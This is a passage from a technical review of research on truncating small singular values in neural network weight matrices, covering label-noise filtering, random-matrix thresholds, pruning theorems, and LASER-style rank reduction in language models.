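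Staats and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, trained networks until they had memorised them, and then deleted singular values, starting with the smallest. In one convolutional layer of a small image network, accuracy on correctly labelled training images dropped sharply only after they had deleted about 90 percent of the values. When all the labels were random, training accuracy dropped sharply after they had deleted about 30 percent. The components with intermediate singular values had stored the memorised labels, although their singular vectors looked random.

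### Filtering networks trained on wrong labels

If intermediate components encode wrong labels and large ones encode the general rule, deleting the intermediate ones might improve accuracy on new images. Staats and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks that had three hidden layers. They set aside 2,000 images for choosing the settings and another 8,000 for the final test. Their procedure works as follows:

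1. Split each layer's weight matrix into singular components, and fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk to estimate σ and the edge.
2. Rank the components by singular value.
3. Shrink the values above the edge to undo level repulsion, but let each component keep its original rank.
4. Delete components in order of rank, starting with the smallest, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the 2,000 images.
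5. Start with the last hidden layer and work back to the first, leaving each layer fixed once it has been filtered.

Shrinking can push a structured value below many of the noisy ones, as the table above shows. The procedure therefore keeps the original ranks, because otherwise it would delete the structured component first. The researchers shrank values only in the first two layers, and only where doing so gave better accuracy on the 2,000 images than deletion alone.

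The edge therefore determines which values to shrink, but the number to delete depends on the held-out images, and the best cut may lie well above the edge. This makes sense for label noise, since the components that store the wrong labels are not just left over from the starting weights.

The researchers trained ten networks at each of several label-noise rates from 0 to 80 percent. All learned their training labels perfectly, but average test accuracy before filtering fell from 57.0 percent with correct labels to 40.6 percent at 40 percent noise and 23.1 percent at 80 percent noise. Filtering raised test accuracy by about 1 percent on average at 20 percent noise and by several percent at higher rates, with a maximum gain of 6 percent. Deletion without shrinking also helped, by up to 2.5 percent at 40 percent noise.

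The gains disappeared when the researchers trained similar networks for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 100, with a different learning-rate schedule. They suggest that the longer training had mixed the rule and the wrong labels within the same components. When they filtered a VGG-19 network already trained on ImageNet, its accuracy rose by 0.3 percent on the images used to choose the settings but did not improve on separate test images. Filtering therefore seems to help when a network has memorised many errors that can still be separated from the rule, which may not be true of a well-trained network.

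Discouraging high rank during training can also protect against wrong labels. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) compares a penalty on the sum of the singular values with ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of their squares. With 60 percent of MNIST training labels replaced at random, the new penalty raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images by 17.78 points over weight decay. In BERT, where the penalty applied to the fine-tuning update, the gain was at most 4.59 points. The penalty influences which labels the network memorises during training, so we can't infer from these results what truncation would do to a network that is already trained.

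### Choosing a threshold

A threshold based on the edge requires an estimate of σ. Computing σ from all the weights in a trained matrix would overestimate it, because the weights include the structured part. One method smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the Marchenko-Pastur curve to it. Another, bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA), ignores the largest and smallest values and compares the rest with those expected from a random matrix. Nishikawa and colleagues used the middle 60 percent of these values.

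Nishikawa and colleagues also added a correction for the finite size of the matrix, because the largest singular value of a random matrix varies slightly around the edge. For the 3,072 by 1,024 example, this correction raises the threshold by only about 0.1 percent. The choice of method for estimating σ can matter more. In the first layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, BEMA classified 226 of the 1,024 components as structured, while the smoothing method classified 260.

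To judge such differences, they estimated the squared cosine between each retained direction and its structured counterpart, then averaged the results, giving more weight to components far above the edge. The two methods scored 0.969 and 0.971. A version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, had 76.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after truncation with either method. When the researchers varied the number of retained components across several networks, the average correlations between the score and test accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.93.

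However, the score calculates the cosines by assuming that the model is correct, without independently measuring the true structured part. Nishikawa and colleagues also chose networks that suited the model, because it often does not describe the spectra of larger networks. Even so, truncation at the edge seems to have reduced the test accuracy of one of these networks, a fully connected network trained on MNIST in batches of 256, from 98.2 to 94.2 percent.

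In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) reported much better results from deletion during training. Every seven epochs, they removed a growing share of the components below the edge, then resumed training. Their fully connected networks reached about 98.5 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 70 to 85 percent for networks trained without deletion.

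Most of that gain is probably due to weak comparison networks. The fully connected networks of Nishikawa and colleagues exceeded 98 percent accuracy on MNIST without any deletion. Berlyand and colleagues attribute the improvement to easier optimisation, a benefit that truncation after training cannot provide. They also warn against deleting every component below the edge at once, because the network may then not learn well.

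The same noise model can describe a fine-tuning update, which is the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) assume that an update combines a low-rank part useful for the new task with noise that damages other abilities. They delete the components of the update below a threshold that Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived for recovering a low-rank matrix from noise. For a square matrix, this threshold is about 15 percent higher than the Marchenko-Pastur edge, because components just above the edge have such unreliable directions that keeping them adds more error than it removes.

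Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons. Filtering the updates recovered 81 percent of the lost performance on average and retained 97 percent of the accuracy on the new tasks.

Deleting any part of an update moves the model back towards its original weights, so some recovery is unsurprising. The researchers therefore also checked the benchmarks that fine-tuning had improved. Their filter kept 73 percent of those gains, while a simple average of the old and new weights kept 56 percent and recovered slightly less of the damage. This supports the idea that the deleted components did more harm than good, although the tests used different tasks rather than altered versions of the same inputs.

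### Theorems about removing the random part

Berlyand and colleagues proved in 2025 that removing R is harmless under certain conditions. Their simplest theorem concerns a network with three weight matrices and no biases, and makes these assumptions about the middle matrix W = S + R:

- R is an N by N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance at most 1/N.
- S has a fixed rank, however large N becomes, and all its non-zero singular values exceed half the Marchenko-Pastur edge.
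- The first and last layers do not amplify signals so strongly that the effect of R on the logits persists as N grows.

The loss in the theorem is the usual classification loss plus μ times the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. As N increases, replacing W with S lowers this loss by about μ‖R‖F² with probability approaching 1, while the change in accuracy approaches zero.

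The reason is that noise changes each output only slightly. For an input v that does not depend on R, each entry of Rv is a sum of many small random terms, and the largest entry is unlikely to be much larger than √(2 ln N/N) times the length of v. This factor is 0.12 for N = 1,000 and 0.04 for N = 10,000. Meanwhile, ‖R‖F² can grow in proportion to N, so removing R reduces the penalty substantially and hardly changes any logit.

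The guaranteed reduction in loss thus comes from the penalty on large weights, and the theorem does not imply that classification improves. The theorem also applies to removing R itself, whereas truncation removes the small components of W. These operations differ because the large components of W contain some noise and the small ones may contain some structure.

Berlyand and colleagues also proved that, under similar assumptions, if a network trained with this penalty converges to a local minimum of the loss, the Frobenius norm of R approaches zero. A fully converged network would then have no random part left to remove. If a layer of a trained network still has a large bulk of apparently random singular values, either training stopped before reaching such a minimum or the theorem's assumptions do not hold for that layer.

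Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, gave a more general certificate that does not require R to be random. For each training example, let v be the input to the layer and let L be the most that the later layers can amplify a change, with both changes measured by their largest entry. Removing R changes each logit by at most

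η = L × (the largest absolute entry of Rv).

By the margin argument in the previous section, the example keeps its predicted label if its margin exceeds 2η. This bound can be much tighter than one based on the largest deleted singular value, because it uses the inputs the layer actually receives.

The certificate also gives a condition for lowering the regularised loss. In truncation, the deleted components are perpendicular to the retained ones, so the penalty falls by exactly μ‖R‖F². The classification loss rises by at most twice the average η, so the total falls whenever this bound is less than μ‖R‖F². For example, if μ = 0.001 and ‖R‖F² = 100, an average η below 0.05 is enough.

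Berlyand and colleagues used random matrix theory to prove a bound on the average η when R has independent Gaussian entries that do not depend on the layer's inputs. The bound is proportional to the Marchenko-Pastur edge of R and, with high probability, shrinks as the layer gets wider. The difficulty in practice is L, which they have not estimated for modern transformer blocks. Khromov and Singh showed through measurements on ResNet50 that worst-case estimates of such constants can be very loose.

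### Pruning a vision transformer

In 2025 experiments on vision transformers, Berlyand and colleagues found that deleting small singular values "significantly degraded" performance, even though the theory suggests that we could delete everything below the edge. They left this step out of their method and instead used the singular values to decide how many individual weights to remove from each layer, removing more from layers that looked more random. With this method, they pruned about 30 percent of the ViT-B/16 model's weights and lost 1.1 points of accuracy on ImageNet before any fine-tuning.

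In 2026 Berlyand and colleagues pruned ViT-B/16, which had an accuracy of 85.11 percent, and compared magnitude pruning with three methods that use the Marchenko-Pastur fit. The direct random-matrix method removes or thins out the part of each matrix below the edge. SER (sparsify-estimate-restore) prunes too much at first and then restores the most useful weights, using the fit as a guide to how much each layer can lose. The hybrid method uses magnitude pruning at low sparsity and SER at higher sparsity. All four methods included one epoch of fine-tuning after each round of pruning.

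| Method | Accuracy with 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 84.46% | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Direct random-matrix method | 84.55% | 82.57% | 71.53% |
| SER | 84.55% | 83.27% | 77.94% |
| Hybrid | 84.64% | 83.37% | 78.01% |

At 50 percent sparsity, the direct method beat magnitude pruning by 0.9 points, which suggests that the edge contains some useful information. The hybrid did better than both but remained 1.74 points below the original model. At 70 percent sparsity, SER scored 6.4 points higher than the direct method, so deciding which weights to restore mattered more than the initial division into noise and structure. Because every result includes fine-tuning, the table does not show how much damage the deletions alone caused.

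Berlyand and colleagues describe the direct method as too coarse for modern vision transformers and do not claim that every direction below the edge is noise. Layers within the same model also differ widely in how well the Marchenko-Pastur curve fits their spectra. In one matrix of ViT-B/16, 99.73 percent of the spectrum belonged to the bulk and the curve fitted it with an error of 0.01. In another, the bulk made up 73 percent and the error was 0.74, so an edge calculated for that matrix does little to separate noise from structure. The next section covers transformers in which even the smallest singular values carry information.

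### From wrong labels to perturbed inputs

The image experiments above measured accuracy on unaltered images. Resistance to label noise differs from robustness to input noise because the errors are in the training labels, not the test images. No published experiment appears to truncate weight matrices at the Marchenko-Pastur edge and then measure accuracy under random noise, image corruption or adversarial attack.

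The closest work filters the signals inside a network instead of its weights. *EigenShield* (2025) uses random matrix theory to filter subspaces as a defence for models that process both images and text. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that projecting a network's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, onto their dominant directions can improve robustness. Filtering activations this way ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, while weight truncation ranks them by how much the weights amplify a signal, so success with *EigenShield* would not show that weight truncation improves robustness.

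Label-noise filtering could still affect robustness. A network that memorises a wrong label misclassifies that training image and perhaps others very close to it. Removing the memorised label might eliminate this small misclassified region and move the decision boundary away from nearby, correctly classified images. We could test this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images and comparing the networks of Staats and colleagues before and after filtering.

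The single-layer calculation also predicts that deleting the bulk would help somewhat against random noise. In the 3,072 by 1,024 example, the random starting matrix has a root-mean-square gain of 0.71. If training leaves most of the bulk in place, deleting it would remove a considerable part of the layer's average response to pixel noise. The worst-case gain would barely change, since even the shrinking step would reduce a singular value of 10 by only 1 percent.

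The margin rule holds for any input for which we can calculate η, including an attacked image. If such an image fools the full network with a margin of more than 2η, it also fools the truncated network. A deletion that hardly changes the logits can therefore undo only those attacks in which the wrong class wins narrowly.

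## When the smallest singular values carry information

A small singular value means that a layer amplifies a direction weakly. The direction can still matter if the layer's inputs along it are large or if the final prediction depends on small differences in the output. This is the main reason truncation reduces accuracy. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found important small components inside the layers of transformers. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found them in the matrix that produces the logits.

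### Small components inside transformer layers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. In the attention part of each layer, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the attention-output matrix combines the results. The feed-forward part then expands each vector with an up-projection matrix and shrinks it again with a down-projection matrix. Llama models also have a gate matrix of the same shape as the up-projection.

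Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of these matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the upper and lower limits of the Marchenko-Pastur range. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no value can fall below it. BERT's up-projection turns 768 numbers into 3,072, so q is 1/4 and the random range runs from 0.5σ to 1.5σ. Under this model, a value below 0.5σ is evidence of learning, as is one above 1.5σ.

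The researchers then checked whether the unusual components were related to the data. They ran ordinary text through each model and calculated the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs, whose eigenvectors are the main directions in which those inputs vary. For each input direction v of the weight matrix, they recorded the largest cosine between v and any eigenvector. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would typically score about 0.12. In the up-projection of BERT's block 10, directions at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, while those within the random range scored much lower.

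This overlap shows that the small components have learned something about the structure of the data, but not how much they contribute. A direction can score highly by matching an eigenvector along which the inputs hardly vary. To measure the contribution directly, Staats and colleagues deleted one tenth of the singular components from every Pythia matrix of a given type and measured the increase in perplexity on text from books, without retraining. They repeated this for each tenth of the spectrum and each type of matrix:

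| Matrix type in Pythia | Unusually small singular values? | Effect of deleting different parts of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | No | Largest tenth matters most, and the effect declines towards the smallest |
| Attention output | No | Little effect beyond the largest values |
| Up-projection and down-projection | Yes | Largest tenth matters most, but the smallest matters more than the middle tenths |

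The pattern differs somewhat between models. In Llama, the key and value matrices, which are not square, also have unusually small singular values that overlap with the data in some layers. The gate and up-projection matrices do too, but the down-projection matrix shows little overlap.

The shape of a matrix helps explain when its smallest singular values carry information. A square random matrix has many singular values close to zero, and the corresponding components contribute almost nothing for inputs of ordinary size. A matrix four times as wide as it is tall starts with no singular values near zero, so training can lower the gain along one direction and still leave it large enough to affect the output.

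In Pythia, the largest components already overlapped with the data after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The smallest components in the down-projection developed their overlap only late in training. Staats and colleagues suggest that these smallest components may encode more sophisticated concepts, but they did not identify what any of them represents.

Components that look random can also be necessary. In another experiment, Staats and colleagues trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with its logits multiplied by 15. Tiny changes to the weights were then enough to fit the data, so the weights stayed close to their random starting values. Deleting the smallest 20 percent of the singular values considerably reduced this network's accuracy but hardly affected an ordinary network.

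They then trained two networks with one more hidden layer, keeping the first two layers of one fixed at their random starting values. The network with fixed layers reached 46 percent accuracy, and the other reached 53.5 percent. When they deleted enough components from the first two layers of each network to remove 80 percent of the sum of the singular values, the network with fixed layers fell to random guessing, while the other stayed at about 50 percent. The later layers of the network with fixed layers had adapted to the exact output of the random ones.

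### Fine-tuning and the conflicting evidence

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one tenth of the components from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. When they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, any change in the final accuracy was within the variation between five training runs. Accuracy fell sharply when they deleted the smallest tenth after fine-tuning. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth could be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

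The researchers conclude that fine-tuning makes the small components important. The experiment does not fully establish this, because when components were deleted before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning could have repaired the damage. It could not repair everything, since deleting the largest tenth before fine-tuning still lowered accuracy considerably. But the Pythia results show that small components can matter without fine-tuning on a task. A fairer comparison would delete the same components from both versions of BERT, without further training, and measure the damage on a task that both can perform.

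Staats and colleagues use their result to reconcile two earlier findings. Hsu and colleagues reported that plain SVD often destroys most of a language model's task performance. As Xu notes, deleting the smallest tenth of each layer's singular values from their fine-tuned BERT did as much damage as deleting the second-largest tenth. But Sharma and colleagues improved the accuracy of some language models by truncating them. Staats and colleagues point out that Hsu's team fine-tuned before truncating, whereas Sharma's team tested models without additional fine-tuning.

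This may be part of the explanation, but the two teams also differed in what they truncated. Hsu's team truncated every layer, while Sharma's team searched for particular matrices where truncation helped (the LASER method, described in the next section). Truncation could help in a few selected matrices and still do damage in most of the others.

Staats and colleagues also warn that truncating an aligned model, one trained to follow its developers' intentions, could remove that alignment. They reason that alignment is a kind of fine-tuning and may therefore depend on small components. They cite evidence that alignment can lower performance on some tasks, so a better task score after truncation might be a sign that some of the alignment has been lost. They inferred this risk from the BoolQ experiment and did not test it by truncating an aligned model and measuring its behaviour. The abstract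 of the 2025 version omits the warning.

### Weak directions used by other parts of the network

The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding, converts the final hidden state (the vector from which the model predicts the next token) into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Directions with small singular values in this matrix have little effect on the logits. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) tested whether signals along these directions matter in three LLaMA-2 models. He called the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" and measured how the loss changed when he filtered signals along them out of the internal vectors.

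In the 13-billion-parameter model, filtering these signals out after an early layer greatly increased the loss. The feed-forward part of layer 3 adds a large vector to the marker at the start of the text, and this vector lies almost entirely within the dark directions. The attention weights for each token must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant to an attention head, the head can put most of its weight on this marker, which becomes an "attention sink". Without the sink, the head mixes in content from other tokens. Cancedda found that text generated under these conditions often became repetitive.

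To test this explanation, he swapped the filtered signals between texts but left the starting marker unchanged. Restoring the dark directions then no longer produced a sudden improvement, but it did when he filtered only the marker. He also kept the dark directions and removed the next-weakest 25 percent after layer 12, which raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 and the perplexity from about 11.8 to 15.5.

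Cancedda filtered the signals without changing the weights. Truncating the unembedding matrix would leave the attention sinks intact, because the matrix acts after the last attention layer. But Xu points out that in Cancedda's results, even after the final layers, removing the dark directions raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. Attention sinks cannot explain this difference, because it appears at the very end of the network.

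### Logit distance and prediction change

In Xu's example of this effect, a language model might assign equal probability to "cup" and "glass" after the words "She poured the milk into the". Raising both logits by the same amount does not affect the choice between them, but a small change in the difference between the logits can determine which word the model chooses.

Logit distance is the sum of the squared changes in the logits, after subtracting any change common to every token. Prediction change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities shift. When the logit changes are small, it is about half their variance, with each token weighted by its probability.

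Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50 percent, and we raise the first logit by ε and lower the second by ε. The logit distance is then 2ε², and the prediction change is about ε²/2. With ε = 0.5, the logit distance is only 0.5, but the probability of "cup" rises to 73 percent. If we instead raise 50 very unlikely tokens by 0.5 and lower another 50 by the same amount, the logit distance is 25, but the prediction hardly changes.

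For a single component σuvᵀ of the unembedding, the prediction change divided by the logit distance is approximately

½ Varₚ(u),

where u is the component's pattern of logit changes across the vocabulary and Varₚ is the variance weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The singular value cancels out. It depends on how much the whole vocabulary varies along a direction, whereas the prediction depends on how much the few plausible tokens differ.

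Xu tested this on ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Each model predicted the token after a 128-token passage of web text. Xu divided the unembedding's directions into 20 equal bands and replaced the hidden state's component in one band with its average over 512 other passages. For comparison, he made changes of the same length in random subspaces and measured the effects on 1,024 passages.

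Changes in the bottom band moved the logits only 9 to 29 percent as far as random changes did, but changed the predictions several times as much. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the average prediction change was 3.5 times as large. Across the ten models, the most likely token changed in 25 to 48 percent of passages, compared with 10 to 29 percent for random changes.

Xu's consequence spectrum measures how much predictions change per unit of logit distance, relative to random changes. It stays within about a factor of two of the random level for most bands and rises steeply over the last few. The largest components still matter because they move the logits a long way. In nine of the ten models, removing the top band raised the loss at least as much as removing the bottom one.

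The bottom band matters because the most likely tokens differ along it. Xu took the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two most likely tokens and measured how much of its squared length lay in each band. A random 5 percent of the directions would contain 5 percent of the squared length on average, but the bottom band contained several times as much. Much of this is common to likely tokens in general, and a smaller part comes from the particular context.

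Signals can be strong even in directions with low gain. Just before the final hidden state, the bottom band accounted for 1.5 to 6.6 times its proportional share of the variance. Its average squared singular value was 31 to 41 percent of the average for all directions, so these components were far from zero.

The damage was uneven across passages. The median passage's loss rose about as much as it did under random changes, while the worst-affected tenth of passages accounted for most of the extra loss. In the Pythia models, the extra loss was greatest where the original prediction was most confident, so the problem is not limited to close choices between words like "cup" and "glass".

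Some earlier studies found that models tolerate the removal of directions with the smallest singular values well. Xu cites the study of HARP, a method for detecting false statements by language models. That study found that removing the weakest 5 percent of the unembedding's directions largely preserved the top-ranked tokens. When Xu repeated this removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in only 47 percent of passages, compared with 68 percent after random removals of equal length. The HARP study used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the disagreement.

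### Ranking directions by their effect on the prediction

Xu then truncated the unembedding itself, without retraining, and compared several ways of choosing what to delete. One method deletes the components with the smallest singular values. Another, consequence-ranked truncation, deletes those with the smallest expected effect on the prediction. It gives each component the score

average of ½ s²σ² Varₚ(u),

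where s is how far the hidden state lies from its average along the component's input direction. A component therefore scores highly if the data vary along its input direction, the matrix amplifies that direction and the plausible tokens respond differently to it. Ranking by singular value uses only σ.

| Method for deleting 20% of the rank | Increase in loss compared with random truncation |
|---|---|
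| Smallest singular values | 0.11 to 1.24 nats more |
| Smallest expected effect on the prediction | 0.07 to 0.28 nats less |

A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and each additional nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Deleting the smallest singular values therefore made perplexity 1.1 to 3.5 times as high as random truncation did. The two methods in the table chose components that overlapped by at most 27 percent.

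A form of activation-weighted truncation that minimises the error in the logits on real hidden states did slightly better still in most models. About half of what it removed lay in the bottom 20 percent of the singular directions. Many small components are therefore expendable, but we cannot tell which ones from their singular values.

### Margins can shrink faster than noise

Truncation reduces a layer's average response to random noise, but it can also reduce the margin that protects a prediction from that noise. To compare the two effects at the unembedding, let w be the difference between the vectors of the two leading tokens and m the margin between their logits. The smallest change in the final hidden state that produces a tie has length m/‖w‖. If random noise has standard deviation s in every direction of the hidden state, it changes the margin with standard deviation s‖w‖. Robustness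 to worst-case changes and robustness to random noise therefore both depend on m/‖w‖.

Suppose the deleted components contain 20 percent of the squared length of w. Xu found shares of 18 to 28 percent in the bottom band for shorter web passages and for models trained to follow instructions. Truncation then multiplies ‖w‖ by √0.8, a reduction of 11 percent, so the prediction becomes more robust only if the margin shrinks by less than 11 percent. The following example starts with a margin of 2 and noise that changes it with a standard deviation of 1:

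| Contribution of the deleted components to the margin | Margin after truncation | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that noise reverses the two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.89 | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.89 | 3.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 13.2% |

In the third row, the deleted components contribute 20 percent of the margin, the same as their share of the squared length of w. Truncation still makes a reversal more likely, because in percentage terms the margin falls almost twice as much as the noise.

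One of Xu's experiments suggests that a contribution of this size is realistic. He paired passages so that the second passage's most likely token was the first's second most likely, then replaced the first passage's bottom-band component with the second's. In nine of the ten models, this closed a median of 15 to 54 percent of the gap between the two passages' preferences, beyond the effect of random replacements. That is about as much as would be expected from the bottom band's share of w.

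Xu did not measure margins after truncation or test the models on perturbed inputs, so this consequence for robustness is an inference. Input noise may also reach the final hidden state more strongly along some directions than others. The calculation also covers only two tokens. In eight of the ten models, the new top token was the old runner-up less often than after random changes. A third token can overtake the top token before the runner-up does, which would make the prediction less robust than the calculation suggests.

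## Language models under paraphrase and adversarial wording

Researchers test the robustness of language models by rewording questions without changing the correct answer. A paraphrase is an ordinary rewording, while an adversarial rewording is one an attacker has searched for to fool a model. Truncating a single matrix made one language model answer paraphrased questions correctly more often. The evidence on adversarial wording is much weaker and comes from compressing whole models.

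### How LASER chooses a matrix

Layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), the method of Sharma and colleagues, truncates one weight matrix in a finished model and involves no retraining. Three settings define each truncation: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction ρ of the maximum rank to keep. The search for the best settings works as follows:

1. Set aside 20 percent of a task's questions for choosing the settings.
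2. Pick a matrix type, a layer and a value of ρ.
3. Truncate that matrix to the chosen rank and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Measure accuracy on the questions set aside.
5. Repeat for the other combinations, keep the most accurate version, and test it on the remaining 80 percent of the questions.

Most of the searches covered only the two feed-forward matrices (the up-projection and the down-projection) because truncating attention matrices brought smaller gains. Sharma and colleagues list seven values of ρ, from 0.01 to 0.9, so a model with 28 layers has 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 candidates.

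### GPT-J and paraphrased questions

The most detailed experiment tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts with three paraphrased prompts for each. The model has to complete each prompt with the right word. For example, it should complete a prompt about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux with "French".

Truncating a single matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy on these prompts from 13.3 to 24.1 percent. To measure robustness to paraphrase, Sharma and colleagues took the questions the model already answered correctly and calculated the share it got right in every wording. That share rose by about 24.8 percentage points. The gain did not come with the usual drop in accuracy, which rose on both the original and the reworded questions.

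A measure that requires every answer to be right can magnify a modest improvement. If a model's chance of answering each of two paraphrases correctly rises from 60 to 75 percent, and the answers are independent, its chance of getting both right rises from 36 to 56 percent. The prompts also came from handwritten templates, so the experiment tested ordinary rewording, not the worst wording an attacker could find.

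The gain came with slightly worse general language modelling. Perplexity on the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when the researchers truncated an up-projection and to 4.9 when they truncated a down-projection.

The effect of truncation depended heavily on the layer. In the early feed-forward layers of GPT-J, it made predictions worse, and it began to help only around layer 20. The best choice for CounterFact was to cut the last layer's up-projection to 1 percent of its maximum rank. In matrices where truncation helped, performance rose steadily as more components were removed, then fell. Deleting such a matrix entirely could be better than leaving it intact, but it was worse than keeping a few components.

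Truncating several layers by different amounts raised accuracy further, to 29.2 percent. Ordinary magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights in a matrix to zero, produced a similar improvement when applied to one matrix in the later feed-forward layers. The benefit therefore does not seem to depend specifically on removing singular components, and may come from weakening whatever those layers contribute.

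### Other models and tasks

Sharma and colleagues repeated the search for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT from 2019, and for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used eight tasks. The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions before and after the best truncation:

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3 → 19.3% | 13.1 → 24.0% | 35.6 → 37.6% |
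| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 6.1 → 6.7% | 19.6 → 19.5% | 16.5 → 17.2% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0 → 52.3% | 50.2 → 56.2% | 59.3 → 64.5% |
| Gender from a short biography | 87.5 → 93.7% | 70.9 → 97.5% | 75.5 → 88.4% |
| Profession from a short biography | 64.5 → 72.5% | 75.6 → 82.1% | 85.0 → 86.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.2 → 56.2% | 54.9 → 55.6% | 50.5 → 56.2% |
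| Epistemic reasoning (does one statement follow from another?) | 37.1 → 41.8% | 37.1 → 38.3% | 44.8 → 63.4% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0 → 30.7% | 51.8 → 65.9% | 59.5 → 62.0% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. The exceptions were GPT-J on HotPotQA, where it fell by 0.1 points, and RoBERTa on TruthfulQA, where it did not change. Loss increased in six cases, usually while accuracy improved. For example, GPT-J's accuracy at identifying gender rose by 26.6 points, but its loss increased from 3.86 to 4.20, so it must have assigned the correct answer a very low probability on some of the biographies.

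Some of the gains may come from a change in which label a model favours. RoBERTa and GPT-J both start at exactly 37.1 percent on epistemic reasoning, a two-answer task. Both would get this score by giving the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9 percent, and LLaMA-2 scored 63.4 percent after truncation. The repeated score of 56.2 percent on TruthfulQA, also a two-answer task in this experiment, may have the same explanation.

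The best layer to truncate also varied. For LLaMA-2 it was always one of the last eight of the 32 layers. For GPT-J it ranged from layer 7 to layer 27, and for RoBERTa the best layers were spread through most of the model, often with much milder truncation. Each task had its own search, so the table covers up to eight different truncated versions of each model, and we can't determine from it whether any one version would improve on every task.

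### Common words and rival answers

To find out why truncation helped, Sharma and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation. The original model had often predicted a very common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components of the matrix, the model predicted either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another language when the answer was French.

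"The Truth Is in There" suggests that the weight matrix holds several conflicting answers, which combine to produce a generic word. Deleting the minor components leaves fewer answers in conflict with the correct one. Accuracy improved most on the facts that appeared least often in the Pile, perhaps because the model had learned them too weakly to outweigh the generic words.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give a more specific account, in which feed-forward layers tend to learn which word usually follows another, while attention layers learn to use information from earlier in the text. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, gave "the", a natural continuation, a probability of 49.9 percent and "Spain" 7.9 percent. After truncation with LASER, the probability of "the" fell to 2.7 percent and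 that of "Spain" rose to 30.0 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on artificial sequences to study this under controlled conditions. Each sequence contained a trigger token several times. Half the time, the token after the trigger was an answer that stayed the same within a sequence but differed between sequences, so the model had to look back to find it. Otherwise, it was a generic token that was the same in every sequence.

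The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 50 percent, which was correct for this data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the sequence's own answer to about 98 percent. The attention layer had learned to ignore the generic token, and the feed-forward layer had stored it. The generic association appeared in training before the model learned to retrieve the answer from earlier in the sequence.

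Whether removing that layer improves the model depends on the test. If the sequence's own answer is always correct, the loss falls from about 0.69 to 0.02 nats. On sequences like those used in training, where the generic token is correct half the time, the loss rises from 0.69 to at least 1.97 nats. The "noise" in this experiment is therefore accurate knowledge about the training data that is unhelpful on a test of specific answers. This would also explain why GPT-J's perplexity rose while its factual accuracy improved.

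The account does not require the generic association to be in the feed-forward layers. In a version of the small model without feed-forward layers, Chen and colleagues found the association in a single direction of an attention value matrix, and low-rank truncation could remove it when generic tokens were not too frequent.

CounterFact's scoring may also exaggerate the benefit for GPT-J. The model had to answer in a single token, so it failed if it began with "the", even if continuing would have produced a correct statement such as "the centre of Spain". LLaMA-2 could generate up to ten tokens, and its accuracy rose by only 2 points. But RoBERTa also gained only 2 points, even though it was held to the single-token rule, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. One could test this by preventing the original GPT-J from answering with common words and measuring how much of the 11-point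 gain remains.

### How much the search contributes

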